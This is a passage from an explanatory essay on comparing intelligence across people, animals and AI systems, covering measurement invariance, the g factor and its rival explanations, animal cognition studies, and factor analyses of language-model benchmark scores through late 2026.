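If these conditions hold, the more intelligent agent is the one that needs less experience, on average, to reach the chosen level. The third condition is practical. In theory we could subtract what each agent knew at the start, but Chollet thinks measuring that knowledge in full would generally be impractical.

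A person and a chess engine fail the first condition because the engine can't learn most of what a person can. Limiting the comparison to chess to get around this would ignore everything the engine lacks and give the narrowest specialist the greatest advantage. Chollet rules this out for claims about human-like general intelligence, saying that such a comparison makes sense only if the system can learn the same range of tasks as a typical person.

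#### Does the test measure the same thing in both?

Psychologists have a related requirement called measurement invariance. A simple model of a test is

score = *a* + *b* × true level + error,

where *a* and *b* are constants. The test is invariant between two groups if *a* and *b* are the same in both, so that people with the same true level can expect the same score whichever group they belong to. If *a* were ten points higher in one group, its members would score ten points more for the same ability. *Position* (2025), which urges researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests, applies this requirement to people and language models. Where it fails, either the test is flawed or the thing it measures is different in the two groups.

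A person who multiplies two eight-digit numbers in her head must have an exceptional working memory, but the same answer from a pocket calculator tells us nothing about its working memory. Inferring a capacity from a correct answer is a subtler problem with language models. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) observe in *Machine Psychometrics* that a model may answer correctly by reasoning, by completing a memorized pattern or by searching with a tool, and that an accuracy score doesn't distinguish these.

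Some direct evidence comes from questionnaires, which can work well in people and measure something else in a machine. They often include statements that point in opposite directions, such as "I enjoy parties" and "I avoid crowds", and people who agree with one tend to disagree with the other. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, reports correlations between such opposed scales of −0.69 to −0.82 in people and +0.61 to +0.81 in language models, which means that models that agreed with one set of statements tended to agree with its opposite too. Response bias, a habit of answering in a certain way whatever the question, accounted for 81–90% of the variation in the models' answers and 9–16% in people's. These results concern attitudes, and a habit of agreeing has less room to affect an arithmetic test with one right answer per question.

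A failure of this kind doesn't prove that the machine lacks the trait. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends redesigning the test for computational systems before giving up the idea that they have the trait, because the method may be at fault. If it is, the result counts as a blank, like the fish's unanswered riddle.

Some researchers consider strict invariance too demanding even for comparisons between people. According to *GYROval*, they include Christian Welzel, who created an index of "emancipative values" that social scientists use to compare countries. That index fails the strict requirement across countries, and only its questions on "pro-choice" attitudes pass. Rejecting every comparison that fails would rule out many that people make between human populations.

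#### Do the conditions exclude too much?

These conditions rule out the pairs that people most want to compare. Two schoolchildren meet the conditions easily, but hardly anyone needs a theory to compare them. A person and a fish don't come close, and neither do a person and a language model, which starts from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and cannot learn to swim. A critic could fairly say that a method for comparing different kinds of agent is of little use if it only works for agents of the same kind.

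Part of the answer is that the conditions apply only to certain claims. Measurement invariance matters when we infer a difference in some underlying trait from a difference in scores, but we don't need it to know who won a game of chess. Likewise, Chollet's conditions apply to the claim that one agent is more intelligent in his sense, but a hospital can find out which of two systems detects more tumours without considering how either learned. Dominance doesn't require a common trait either, only tasks that both agents can attempt and an accurate record of those that one cannot do.

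The critic still has a point about the word "intelligence". If the conditions fail for nearly every pair of unlike agents, the many people who call a model smarter or dumber than a person are either making an unjustified claim or talking about a list of task results. The second reading is more charitable, but it leaves them with the problems of choosing the tasks, weighting them and handling scores of zero.

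### Comparing without a common scale

Dumouchel accepts that there is no "universal scale" for human and artificial intelligence. He thinks neither is a single faculty, since human intelligence is a cluster of abilities and AI a loose collection of techniques. Comparisons between them are "local and partial", as when a program diagnoses cancer as accurately as a trained doctor. He thinks it is a badly put question whether AI can surpass us, because in one sense it obviously can. People build computers to calculate faster than they can, just as they build cranes to lift more, and a computer as slow and error-prone as a person would be useless to them.

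This suggests one reason people and machines so often have crossing profiles. Engineers rarely build a machine that is worse than a person at everything, because nobody would buy it. Even a cheap calculator is better than a person at arithmetic. People will therefore seldom dominate the machines they use, however many capacities those machines lack.

But Dumouchel goes too far when he says that "no general conclusions can be drawn". Even without a universal scale, one agent can be at least as good as another at everything on a long list, as GPT-5 is compared with GPT-4. If a machine were ever at least as good as a person at everything on such a list, we could rank those two as well. Dumouchel was also writing in 2019, when his examples were programs that recognized tumours or cats. A single model that can translate, write code and discuss history allows far more local comparisons, even if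 they still don't add up to one number.

Dumouchel thinks comparison is mainly useful for understanding both kinds of agent better. Human beings are individuals who occupy one place at a time and act from there. Someone who sees a chair locates it partly as something to sit on or avoid bumping into, and another person across the room sees it from a different side and with different purposes. People therefore disagree, can criticize one another, and can each answer for what they do. A program that recognizes the same chair has no such stake in where the chair stands, even if it reports the position more accurately than either person.

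## Do mental capacities rise and fall together in humans and other animals?

In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, Alexander extends a correlation among American students' test scores to chimps, cows and fish. Psychologists have studied for more than a century whether people's mental abilities are correlated. The evidence about other animals is newer and much weaker.

### How psychologists extract g

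In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one mental test usually did well on others. He summarized this pattern with a *general factor*, or g. Psychologists call the pattern the positive manifold, and have since found it with many kinds of tests and in many populations.

The method is factor analysis, which Fleishman and colleagues also used to sort the strengths of Navy recruits. In its simplest form, each test has a loading on g, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Suppose that vocabulary and arithmetic correlate at 0.56, vocabulary and puzzles at 0.48, and arithmetic and puzzles at 0.42. If *v*, *a* and *p* are the three loadings, then

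*v* × *a* = 0.56, *v* × *p* = 0.48, *a* × *p* = 0.42,

so *v*² = 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64.

The loadings are therefore 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for puzzles. Squaring them gives the share of the variation in each test's scores that g accounts for, which is 64%, 49% and 36%. The rest comes from abilities specific to the test and from luck. To estimate a person's g, a psychologist averages the person's test scores, giving more weight to tests with higher loadings. The weights in this composite score come from the correlations in a population, so nobody has to judge how much each capacity matters. But a different population or list of tests would give different weights.

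Real test batteries don't fit this simple model exactly, because two vocabulary tests correlate more closely than g alone would predict. Psychologists therefore place narrower factors, such as verbal ability, below g. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reports that g typically accounts for about 40% of the variation in human test scores. It also predicts success at school and at work better than specific abilities do.

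### Is 0.72 a fair figure?

In *Validity of the SAT® for Predicting First-Year Grades*, a report for the College Board, which runs the SAT, Beard and Marini (2018) examined 221,485 students who entered 162 American colleges in 2013. They estimated the correlation between critical reading and mathematics at 0.73, almost the same as Alexander's 0.72. This estimate is for a less selected group than the students at any one college, who resemble one another partly because the college chose them by their scores. The uncorrected correlation among students at the same college is 0.51. With that correlation, the better reader in a random pair of students is also better at mathematics about 67% of the time, compared with about 76% for a correlation of 0.73.

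Alexander's figure is therefore right for people who take the SAT but high for mental tests in general. If one factor accounted for 40% of the variation in ten equally correlated tests, each pair would correlate at only about 0.33.

Alexander's own example of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, fits the lower figure better. Kasparov scored 135 on an IQ test, which Alexander says can seem surprisingly low for the best chess player on earth or surprisingly high for someone selected only for chess. The best of a billion people at anything is about six standard deviations above average. If chess ability and IQ correlated at 0.33, we would expect the best chess player in a billion to have an IQ of about 130. At 0.72, the expected IQ would be about 165. One man's score is weak evidence, but Kasparov's is roughly what an ordinary correlation between mental abilities predicts.

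### Three explanations of one pattern

Many psychologists think g reflects a single quantity in the brain, such as how fast it processes information. But van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) point out in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* that no candidate is generally accepted as the cause, and that correlations alone can't establish that a single cause exists. At least two other explanations predict the same positive correlations.

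Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist of the early twentieth century, proposed that the mind contains many small, independent processes and that each test uses a sample of them. If there are 1,000 equally important processes and each test uses 500 at random, two tests will share about 250. Their scores will then correlate at about 0.5, even though no single ability produces this correlation.

Van der Maas and colleagues list three objections that Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised against Thomson's theory. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, even though they should use few processes. Tests that seem unrelated, such as scanning a picture and scanning one's memory, correlate highly, while repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly. And brain damage sometimes destroys a single ability, whereas the theory predicts that it will weaken many.

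Van der Maas and colleagues prefer an explanation they call mutualism, which they introduce by imagining a survey of lakes. Lakes with clean water might also have more plants and more fish, so that all the measurements correlated. But biologists wouldn't need to posit a general lake factor, because clean water helps plants and plants help fish. Mental abilities may likewise help one another grow, as when a better short-term memory helps a child learn better strategies, which then help her remember more. Their model says that ability *i* grows at the rate

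d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ,

where *x*ᵢ is the level of the ability, *a*ᵢ sets how fast it grows, *K*ᵢ is the limit it would reach on its own, and *M*ᵢⱼ is how much ability *j* helps it. When growth stops,

*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ.

An adult's level on each ability therefore also depends on her limits for the others. If two abilities have limits that are independent and vary equally across people, and each ability raises the other with a weight of 0.2, their final levels correlate at about 0.38. This is close to the correlations we see between mental tests.

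Researchers can't tell these explanations apart using test scores from a single date, because very different causes can produce the same correlations. They have to follow the same children for years to see whether progress in one ability leads to progress in another.

Alexander doesn't need to choose, since he defends only the correlations and denies that intelligence has an essence. The choice matters more for other species. If g were a single quantity like processing speed, we could ask how much of it an octopus has. If Thomson or van der Maas is right, there may be no such quantity, because g only summarizes how scores vary among people. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* makes the related point that the g factor describes a population and doesn't measure how general any one agent's abilities are.

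### Gardner's separate intelligences

The American psychologist Howard Gardner rejected the idea of one general intelligence in *Frames of Mind* (1983). He proposed seven intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, interpersonal (understanding other people) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added an eighth, for recognizing plants, animals and other things in nature. Much of his evidence came from outside mental testing, such as stroke patients who lost their speech but kept their musical ability, and children who were prodigies in one field but ordinary in the rest.

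Psychologists who study g reply that separate abilities can still correlate. In 2006, Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon gave 200 adults two tests for each of Gardner's eight intelligences. Most of the tests of language, logic, spatial ability, knowledge of nature and understanding of other people loaded substantially on g, while the musical and bodily tests loaded less. Gardner objected that many of the tests required language and logic whatever they were meant to measure, which would make their scores correlate.

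He may be right about some of those tests, and his objection resembles Thomson's explanation of g. But to show that language, logic and spatial ability are independent, he would need good tests of them that don't correlate in a large sample, and a century of testing hasn't produced any. His better point is that intelligence looks more unified if we leave music and dance off the list of abilities. Strength likewise looks more unified if we leave out distance running.

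### Correlations within animal species

Researchers look for g in animals by giving many members of one species several tasks, such as finding food in a maze or telling two smells apart. Burkart and colleagues reviewed these studies, including those below.

| Animals | Number tested | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | 241 | 5 | One general factor, 38% of variation |
| Rhesus macaques | 30 | 6 | One general factor, 48% |
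| Cotton-top tamarins | 22 | 11 | One general factor, no narrower ones |
| Chimpanzees | 106 | 15 | Two factors, no general one |
| Chimpanzees | 99 | 13 | One general factor |
| Border collies | 68 | 6 | One general factor, 17% |
| New Zealand robins | 16 | 6 | One general factor, 34% |

The two groups of chimpanzees took versions of the same battery, but the researchers analysed their scores differently. In the study of 106 chimpanzees, researchers sorted the tasks into domains beforehand, while in the study of 99 they grouped them based on the data. Even for the 99, one common way of presenting the factors seemed to show no general factor, while another showed a clear one.

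Burkart and colleagues conclude that the positive manifold is not unique to humans, and note that the figures for mice are similar to those for people. But the share of variation that one factor accounts for is a misleading measure when there are few tasks. For *n* tasks that all correlate at *r*, the usual method of calculating it gives

share = (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*.

Even with five unrelated tasks, the largest factor accounts for 20% of the variance. If the tasks correlate at 0.185, it accounts for 35%, as much as many of the animal studies report.

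*How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues, 2020) obtained that average correlation by combining 555 correlations between animals' performances on different tasks. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.087 to 0.287, so the average is probably above zero but well below the human figure. If we predict that the better of two animals at one task will also be better at another, we will be right about 56 times out of 100, compared with 50 by guessing.

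Single studies with small samples are hard to trust. In a sample of 20 animals, two unrelated tasks will show a correlation stronger than 0.23, positive or negative, about a third of the time. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, notes that other researchers had found single factors in animals even where many pairs of tasks correlated at less than 0.25.

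Weak correlations can also come from poor measurement. If half the variation in animals' scores on each task is noise, a true correlation of 0.37 will appear as 0.185. Animals' abilities may therefore be correlated almost as strongly as people's, but nobody can tell until the tests are more reliable.

The best evidence that animal g is more than a statistical pattern comes from mice. Burkart and colleagues report that mice with higher g also did better on separate tests of reasoning, and that measures of fear and running speed did not explain g. Training working memory in mice raised their g, mostly by improving their attention. Unlike a correlation, such an experiment shows that changing one thing can improve performance on several tasks.

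Critics still object to calling this common factor general intelligence. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call it "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait", and think it tells us nothing about how minds work or evolved. Some researchers who find such a factor are also cautious about interpreting it. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* describes the factor it found in dogs as only a statistical construct until further tests confirm what it measures.

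### Do some species do better at everything?

Each of these studies compares animals within one species, but Alexander's claim that chimps are smarter than cows compares species. To test such claims, researchers treat each species' average as one data point and ask whether species that do well on one task also do well on others. Burkart and colleagues call a general factor across species G to distinguish it from g.

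Robert Deaner and colleagues combined published experiments on 24 groups of primates and nine kinds of problem, including reaching food by a detour and learning to choose the odd one out. They found strong evidence for G, with great apes ahead of all other primates. In 2007, they reported that G rises with brain size, and that whole-brain size predicts it better than brain size relative to the body. Another team searched the literature on 62 primate species for reports of invention, social learning, tool use, deception and extracting hidden food. One factor accounted for 65% of the variation in these five behaviors, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56 between them, three times the average within animal species.

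Part of the difference arises because species vary much more than members of one species do. A sample that runs from lemurs to gorillas will show stronger correlations than a sample of similar monkeys. Researchers who gave 17 tasks to 99 animals from seven species of apes and monkeys found no G. Burkart and colleagues suggest that these species are so close in general ability that special talents hide the pattern. If so, G separates species that differ widely in general ability but is little help in comparing similar ones, just as "strength" separates Tyson from the grandmother but not from Schwarzenegger.

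Brain size can't fully explain the differences between species either. Alexander attributes these differences mainly to how many neurons each species has, citing the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel. But she and her colleagues found that an African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a human, with only about a third as many in the cerebral cortex, so a ranking by neurons depends on which part of the brain we count. *Arthropod Intelligence?* discusses jumping spiders, whose brains would fit on a pinhead but which often behave in ways that people call intelligent in vertebrates.

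#### Macphail's challenge

In *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* (1982), the psychologist Euan Macphail argued that nobody had shown any difference in intelligence among non-human vertebrates. A goldfish may fail a task that a monkey passes because the fish is less hungry, sees the signal poorly, or finds the required movement difficult. Macphail called such causes contextual variables. He thought researchers should assume that the species are equally intelligent until they rule out these variables, though he didn't claim to have proved them equal. He made an exception for humans because of language.

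Motivation and attention can affect how well animals do on tests. Burkart and colleagues describe experiments in which female marmosets and related monkeys solved more problems than males. The females were more interested in food, while the males spent more time watching for danger. When researchers took into account whether the males were paying attention, the males did as well as the females.

Deaner's results are hard to explain by eyesight or appetite alone, because these would have to favor the same species on nine different kinds of problem. But a contextual variable can also affect performance across many tasks. For example, a species that stays calm around people and strange equipment may do better on every laboratory task, and its success would look like G.

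Reversal learning offers a partial answer. An animal learns that food is under a red cup and not a blue one, and then the experimenter moves the food to the blue cup. Only animals that have learned the first rule go on to the switch, which excludes those that can't see the colours or won't take part. Among the tasks that Deaner and colleagues compared, reversal learning had the strongest association with G. This weakens Macphail's position for primates, but not much for fish or frogs, because Burkart and colleagues found such broad comparisons between species only for primates and birds.

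### Apes and toddlers

In a study published in 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave 16 physical and social tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The physical tasks involved remembering where a reward was, judging which of two amounts was larger, and choosing a tool that would work. The social tasks involved copying a solution, following someone's gaze, and using a person's gestures to find something.

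| | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

On these averages, the children dominate the chimpanzees, because they score the same on physical tasks and higher on social ones. Chimpanzees also dominate orangutans. The profiles don't cross, but they have very different shapes. If children and chimpanzees differed in one general ability, the children should have led on both kinds of task. Someone who saw only the physical results would have judged the two groups equally intelligent.

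*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that Herrmann and colleagues took this as evidence against the view that humans simply have more general intelligence than apes. They think that young children have special skills for learning from other people, which later help them learn everything else. If so, human adults could be better than apes at mathematics because they were better at copying and listening as children.

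Frans de Waal and other primatologists objected that the social tasks were unfair. A human gave the cues to every participant, so only the apes had to respond to a member of another species. The children also had a parent nearby. Both differences could lower the apes' social scores without affecting how well apes understand one another, so the test may underestimate their social abilities. The similar scores on the physical tasks are harder to dismiss, since these disadvantages should, if anything, have lowered the apes' scores there too.

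### A chimpanzee's memory for numbers

A chimpanzee beating adult humans at a mental task would be a clearer case of crossing profiles. In 2007, Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University seemed to have found one. They had taught chimpanzees to touch the numerals 1 to 9 on a screen in ascending order. In the memory test, five numerals appeared in random places for a fraction of a second before white squares covered them. The chimpanzee had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals.

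A young male chimpanzee named Ayumu got about 80% of the trials right whether the numerals stayed on the screen for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds. University students did about as well as Ayumu at 650 milliseconds but fell to about 40% at 210, too short a time to look around the screen. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have an extraordinary working memory for numerals, better than that of human adults.

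But Ayumu had practised with numerals for years, and the students had not. In 2009, Alan Silberberg and David Kearns trained two people on the same task, and their accuracy rose to Ayumu's level. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson also found in 2010 that people could match him with practice. Much of the apparent difference in memory therefore came from experience, as Chollet's conditions for a fair comparison would suggest.

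Ayumu's score remains remarkable, because a chimpanzee matched trained humans at a task that uses human symbols. But he didn't beat them, so the result no longer shows that humans and chimpanzees are each better than the other at some tasks. Alexander allows that humans aren't smarter than chimps in every way, but this example, the best known, doesn't support that claim.

Birds that store food are better examples. Clark's nutcracker, a relative of the crow, buries tens of thousands of pine seeds each autumn and finds many of them months later, which few people could do without a map. Burkart and colleagues point out that natural selection can improve a species' memory for hidden food without improving its other mental abilities, since the birds use this memory for a problem their ancestors faced every year.

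### From one kind to another

An example with invented scores shows why correlations among American students can't establish how species compare. In it, three nutcrackers and three dogs take two tests, one of finding buried seeds and one of following a person's pointing finger.

| | Finding seeds | Following pointing |
|---|---|---|
| Nutcracker A | 70 | 10 |
| Nutcracker B | 80 | 20 |
| Nutcracker C | 90 | 30 |
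| Dog D | 10 | 70 |
| Dog E | 20 | 80 |
| Dog F | 30 | 90 |

The two abilities correlate perfectly among the nutcrackers and also among the dogs. But every nutcracker beats every dog at finding seeds and loses to every dog at following a pointing finger. Across all six animals, the correlation is −0.86. Someone who had tested only nutcrackers would notice that their pointing scores are always 60 below their seed scores, and would predict a pointing score of −40 for Dog E, who actually scores 80.

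The reason is that covariance, the quantity from which we calculate a correlation, has two separate parts:

total covariance = average covariance within groups + covariance between group averages.

Here the part within groups is about +67 and the part between them is −900. Either could change without affecting the other.

The two parts also have different causes. One nutcracker may beat another at both tasks because it is younger, healthier or more used to people. These differences produce correlations among nutcrackers. But all nutcrackers descend from birds that had to find buried seeds, while all dogs descend from animals that lived with people. This ancestry separates nutcrackers from dogs, but it can't produce correlations among nutcrackers because they all share it.

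Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013) give real cases of such reversals in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*. People who respond faster on mental tasks also tend to be more accurate, but when a person hurries, they make more mistakes. They quote an earlier finding that "correlations at one level pose no constraint on correlations at another level".

Besides citing the SAT, Alexander argues that bigger brains and longer childhoods improve many abilities at once, except where an animal is specialized for a task. Van der Maas's model suggests how this might work. Burkart and colleagues note that larger brains take longer to mature, which gives abilities more time to strengthen one another. This is the right kind of argument, since brain size differs between species, but evidence from several species is needed to tell whether it succeeds.

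### What would justify the step?

As with strength, evidence for ranking one species above another has to come from comparing them directly or from finding a common cause of the differences between them. A direct comparison should use many tasks, chosen before anyone knows which species each one favors. Studies of broad samples of primates come closest to meeting this standard. They support ranking great apes above most other primates on average, but they don't let us predict the result on every task.

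A common cause would also let us predict results on tasks nobody has tried, and the correlation between G and brain size makes such a cause plausible. Experiments like training mice are stronger evidence, but they compare members of one species, and the same cause may not operate in another. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* describes a proposal that animals may solve test problems mostly by learning associations, while people more often look for a rule. If so, two species could each have a general factor, but different processes could produce it.

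Burkart and colleagues suggest training animals to solve one kind of problem and then giving them a different kind with the same solution. If animals with high g transferred the solution more often, g would look more like general intelligence and less like a set of separate talents. When they reviewed the field in 2017, nobody had tried this with rodents or primates. They also reported that studies had controlled for motivation and anxiety in rodents but not in primates.

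Some direct evidence supports Alexander's ordering among primates. To test it for his cows and frogs, someone would first have to design tasks that both animals can see, want to do and are physically able to do.

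## Do capacities rise and fall together across AI systems?

Language models are easier to compare than cows and frogs because they can all answer the same written questions, and none fails because it is hungry or afraid of the apparatus. Developers and outside testers have published thousands of their benchmark scores, so researchers can check across a population of models whether those that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others.

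Early answers differed. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors in language models' scores, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac reported a single general factor. That year, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto combined benchmark scores into measures of capability and related them to the amount of computing used in training.

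### One number for each model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wanted to compare models that had never taken the same test. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which fill only about a fifth of the full table. They then gave each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, so that

predicted score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

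The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how steeply scores rise around that point. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 should score about 23% and GPT-5 about 88%.

A computer adjusts all these numbers until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Two models with no test in common still end up on one scale if other models connect them, just as shared opponents let us compare two boxers who never fought each other.

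The scores determine only differences on this scale, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero, and they used the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Epoch AI, the research organization where three of them work, publishes an updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and warns that a value is meaningful only in comparison with other models.

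The choice of benchmarks affects their weights, even though nobody sets the weights by hand. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would in effect double its weight without any change in the models. Similarly, dividing composing into fugues and waltzes raised the brother's count of skills without changing what he could do.

### How much does the number leave out?

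The single number accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in models' scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. If one factor accounts for 71% of the variation in each of two tests, and nothing else connects them, the tests correlate at 0.71. Alexander cites almost exactly this correlation for the two halves of the SAT. However, the scores being predicted were also used to estimate the models' capabilities, so some agreement was to be expected.

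Ho and colleagues also tried to predict a result from outside their data. METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models in METR's data to fit a formula relating capability to the logarithm of this length, and checked it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, accounted for 75%, and the median for single benchmarks was 62%.

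Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models fix bugs in real software, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that Anthropic trains its models more for code and Google DeepMind trains its models more for images.

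They therefore say that one number can't fully describe a model, because one model may be better than another at coding but worse at understanding images. They assumed a single number anyway to see how well the simplest method would work. They also note that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning and leave out much of the work people are paid to do. A model's number can predict its scores on such benchmarks well but be of little use in predicting how well it does that other work.

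### "Claudiness"

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham looked for patterns that a single number doesn't capture. He used principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis. It finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation among models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most remaining variation.

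The first component accounted for about half the variance, and all its weights were positive. If every pair of benchmarks were equally correlated, that share would imply a correlation of a little under 0.5, compared with about 0.33 for typical human mental tests.

The second component gave positive weights to tests of practical work on a computer, such as operating a desktop and playing the factory-building game *Factorio*. It gave negative weights to tests of vision and to the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5. Ho and colleagues describe the same profile as strong in coding but poor in vision and mathematics.

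This component was barely larger than expected from random data, and the remaining components looked like noise. Burnham also had to fill gaps in the table with estimates from each model's five nearest neighbours. These estimates probably made the data look more one-dimensional than it is, because they assume that models with similar scores on some tests also have similar scores on the rest.

Later scores suggest that the second component was real. Epoch AI now calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well at mathematics as we would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude did better at software engineering than their general ECI would predict, and that Claude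 models tended to do worse at mathematics. The mathematics gap may be closing, since it was within one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

### Eight dimensions in six systems

A benchmark score usually mixes several capacities, because a question about a story may require language, memory and an understanding of other people. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. They compare the problem to judging a high jumper. We learn little from the fact that she clears 85% of her jumps unless we know how high the bar was.

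Prunty and colleagues had two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rate how much each of 19,535 questions from 22 benchmarks required each of 18 capacities, on a scale from 0 to 5. They dropped two capacities on which the models' ratings didn't agree and merged those that the same questions tended to require, which left eight dimensions.

They then estimated each system's level on each dimension from the questions it got right and wrong. In their model, the chance of success depends on how far the system's level on each dimension exceeds the question's demand. They combined these margins into a value between their average and the smallest of them, so a strong capacity could only partly make up for a weak one.

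The researchers tested three Google systems (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and three from OpenAI (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-nano and o4-mini). These were the average levels.

| Dimension | Average level of the six systems |
|---|---|
| Semantic memory (knowledge of facts) | 5.59 |
| Social cognition | 4.08 |
| Language | 4.02 |
| Information integration and control | 3.70 |
| Episodic memory (memory of events) | 3.23 |
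| Action planning and simulation | 1.99 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.22 |
| Object permanence (keeping track of hidden objects) | 0.29 |

All six systems had similar strengths and weaknesses, with facts, language and social understanding among their highest scores and the last three dimensions their lowest. They differed more in overall level. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 3.70 across the dimensions and Gemini 3 Flash 3.38, while the other four averaged between about 2.6 and 2.9.

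If two profiles had exactly the same shape but different levels, the higher one would be ahead on every capacity. These profiles only come close to having the same shape, because the stronger systems were much better at some things and about level at others. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 on planning and the next best system scored 2.37, but the systems differed relatively little in knowledge and language.

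The ratings may account for part of the common shape. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that a demand of 4 on one dimension isn't equivalent to a demand of 4 on another. If the raters used a lenient scale for facts and a strict one for object permanence, every system would appear to know facts well and lose track of objects, and people might too. The average of 5.59 for semantic memory is also an extrapolation, since no question was rated above level 4 on any dimension.

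The difference in level also depends on the assumption that all the systems share one constant in the formula. Prunty and colleagues tested their method on 20 simulated systems with known profiles. It recovered the shapes of the profiles well, with a correlation of 0.92 between true and estimated values. The correlation for overall levels was 0.98 when the systems shared a constant, but it fell to 0.12 when each had its own, because raising a system's constant has the same effect on the predictions as raising all its capacities at once.

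The sample is also small, with six systems from two companies, and it includes no Claude models, whose profiles differed most clearly in Burnham's analysis. Gemini 3 Flash was both a rater and one of the systems tested, but Prunty and colleagues argue that rating a question with a human-written rubric is a different task from answering it.

### The leading models of late 2026

Among the best models, it is easy to find pairs in which each model beats the other at something. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a general ECI of 166, compared with 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable scored 167. These leads are small, and Epoch AI's 90% intervals for earlier leading models are about three to five points wide.

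Both companies released successors in November 2026. The Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports these results for the new Fable, the older Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

| | FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | AutomationBench (business tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.9% | 51.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.5% | 41.4% |
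| Gemini 4 Carbon | 61.2% | 53.9% |

Fable 5.2 outscores GPT-6 Astra on both tests, while Gemini beats both models on one test and trails both on the other. Developers choose which results to publish, so their tables can favor their own models. But TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) notes that Gemini's win over Fable appears in Anthropic's own table, and Anthropic had no incentive to exaggerate it.

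Composite scores disagree about which of the newest models is best. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, bases its Intelligence Index on knowledge work, coding, science and general questions, with a quarter of the weight each. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks that model first of 74, with 65 points. But Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, put GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark of 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, biology, chip design and software engineering. They still call the model bad at software engineering.

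In OpenAI's results, GPT-6.2 Astra also outperforms Fable 5.2 outside programming. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra passed a set of legal assignments at more than twice Fable's rate. On a broader test of professional work, OpenAI scored Astra 5.5 points higher, though Fable's score covered only 113 of the 122 tasks.

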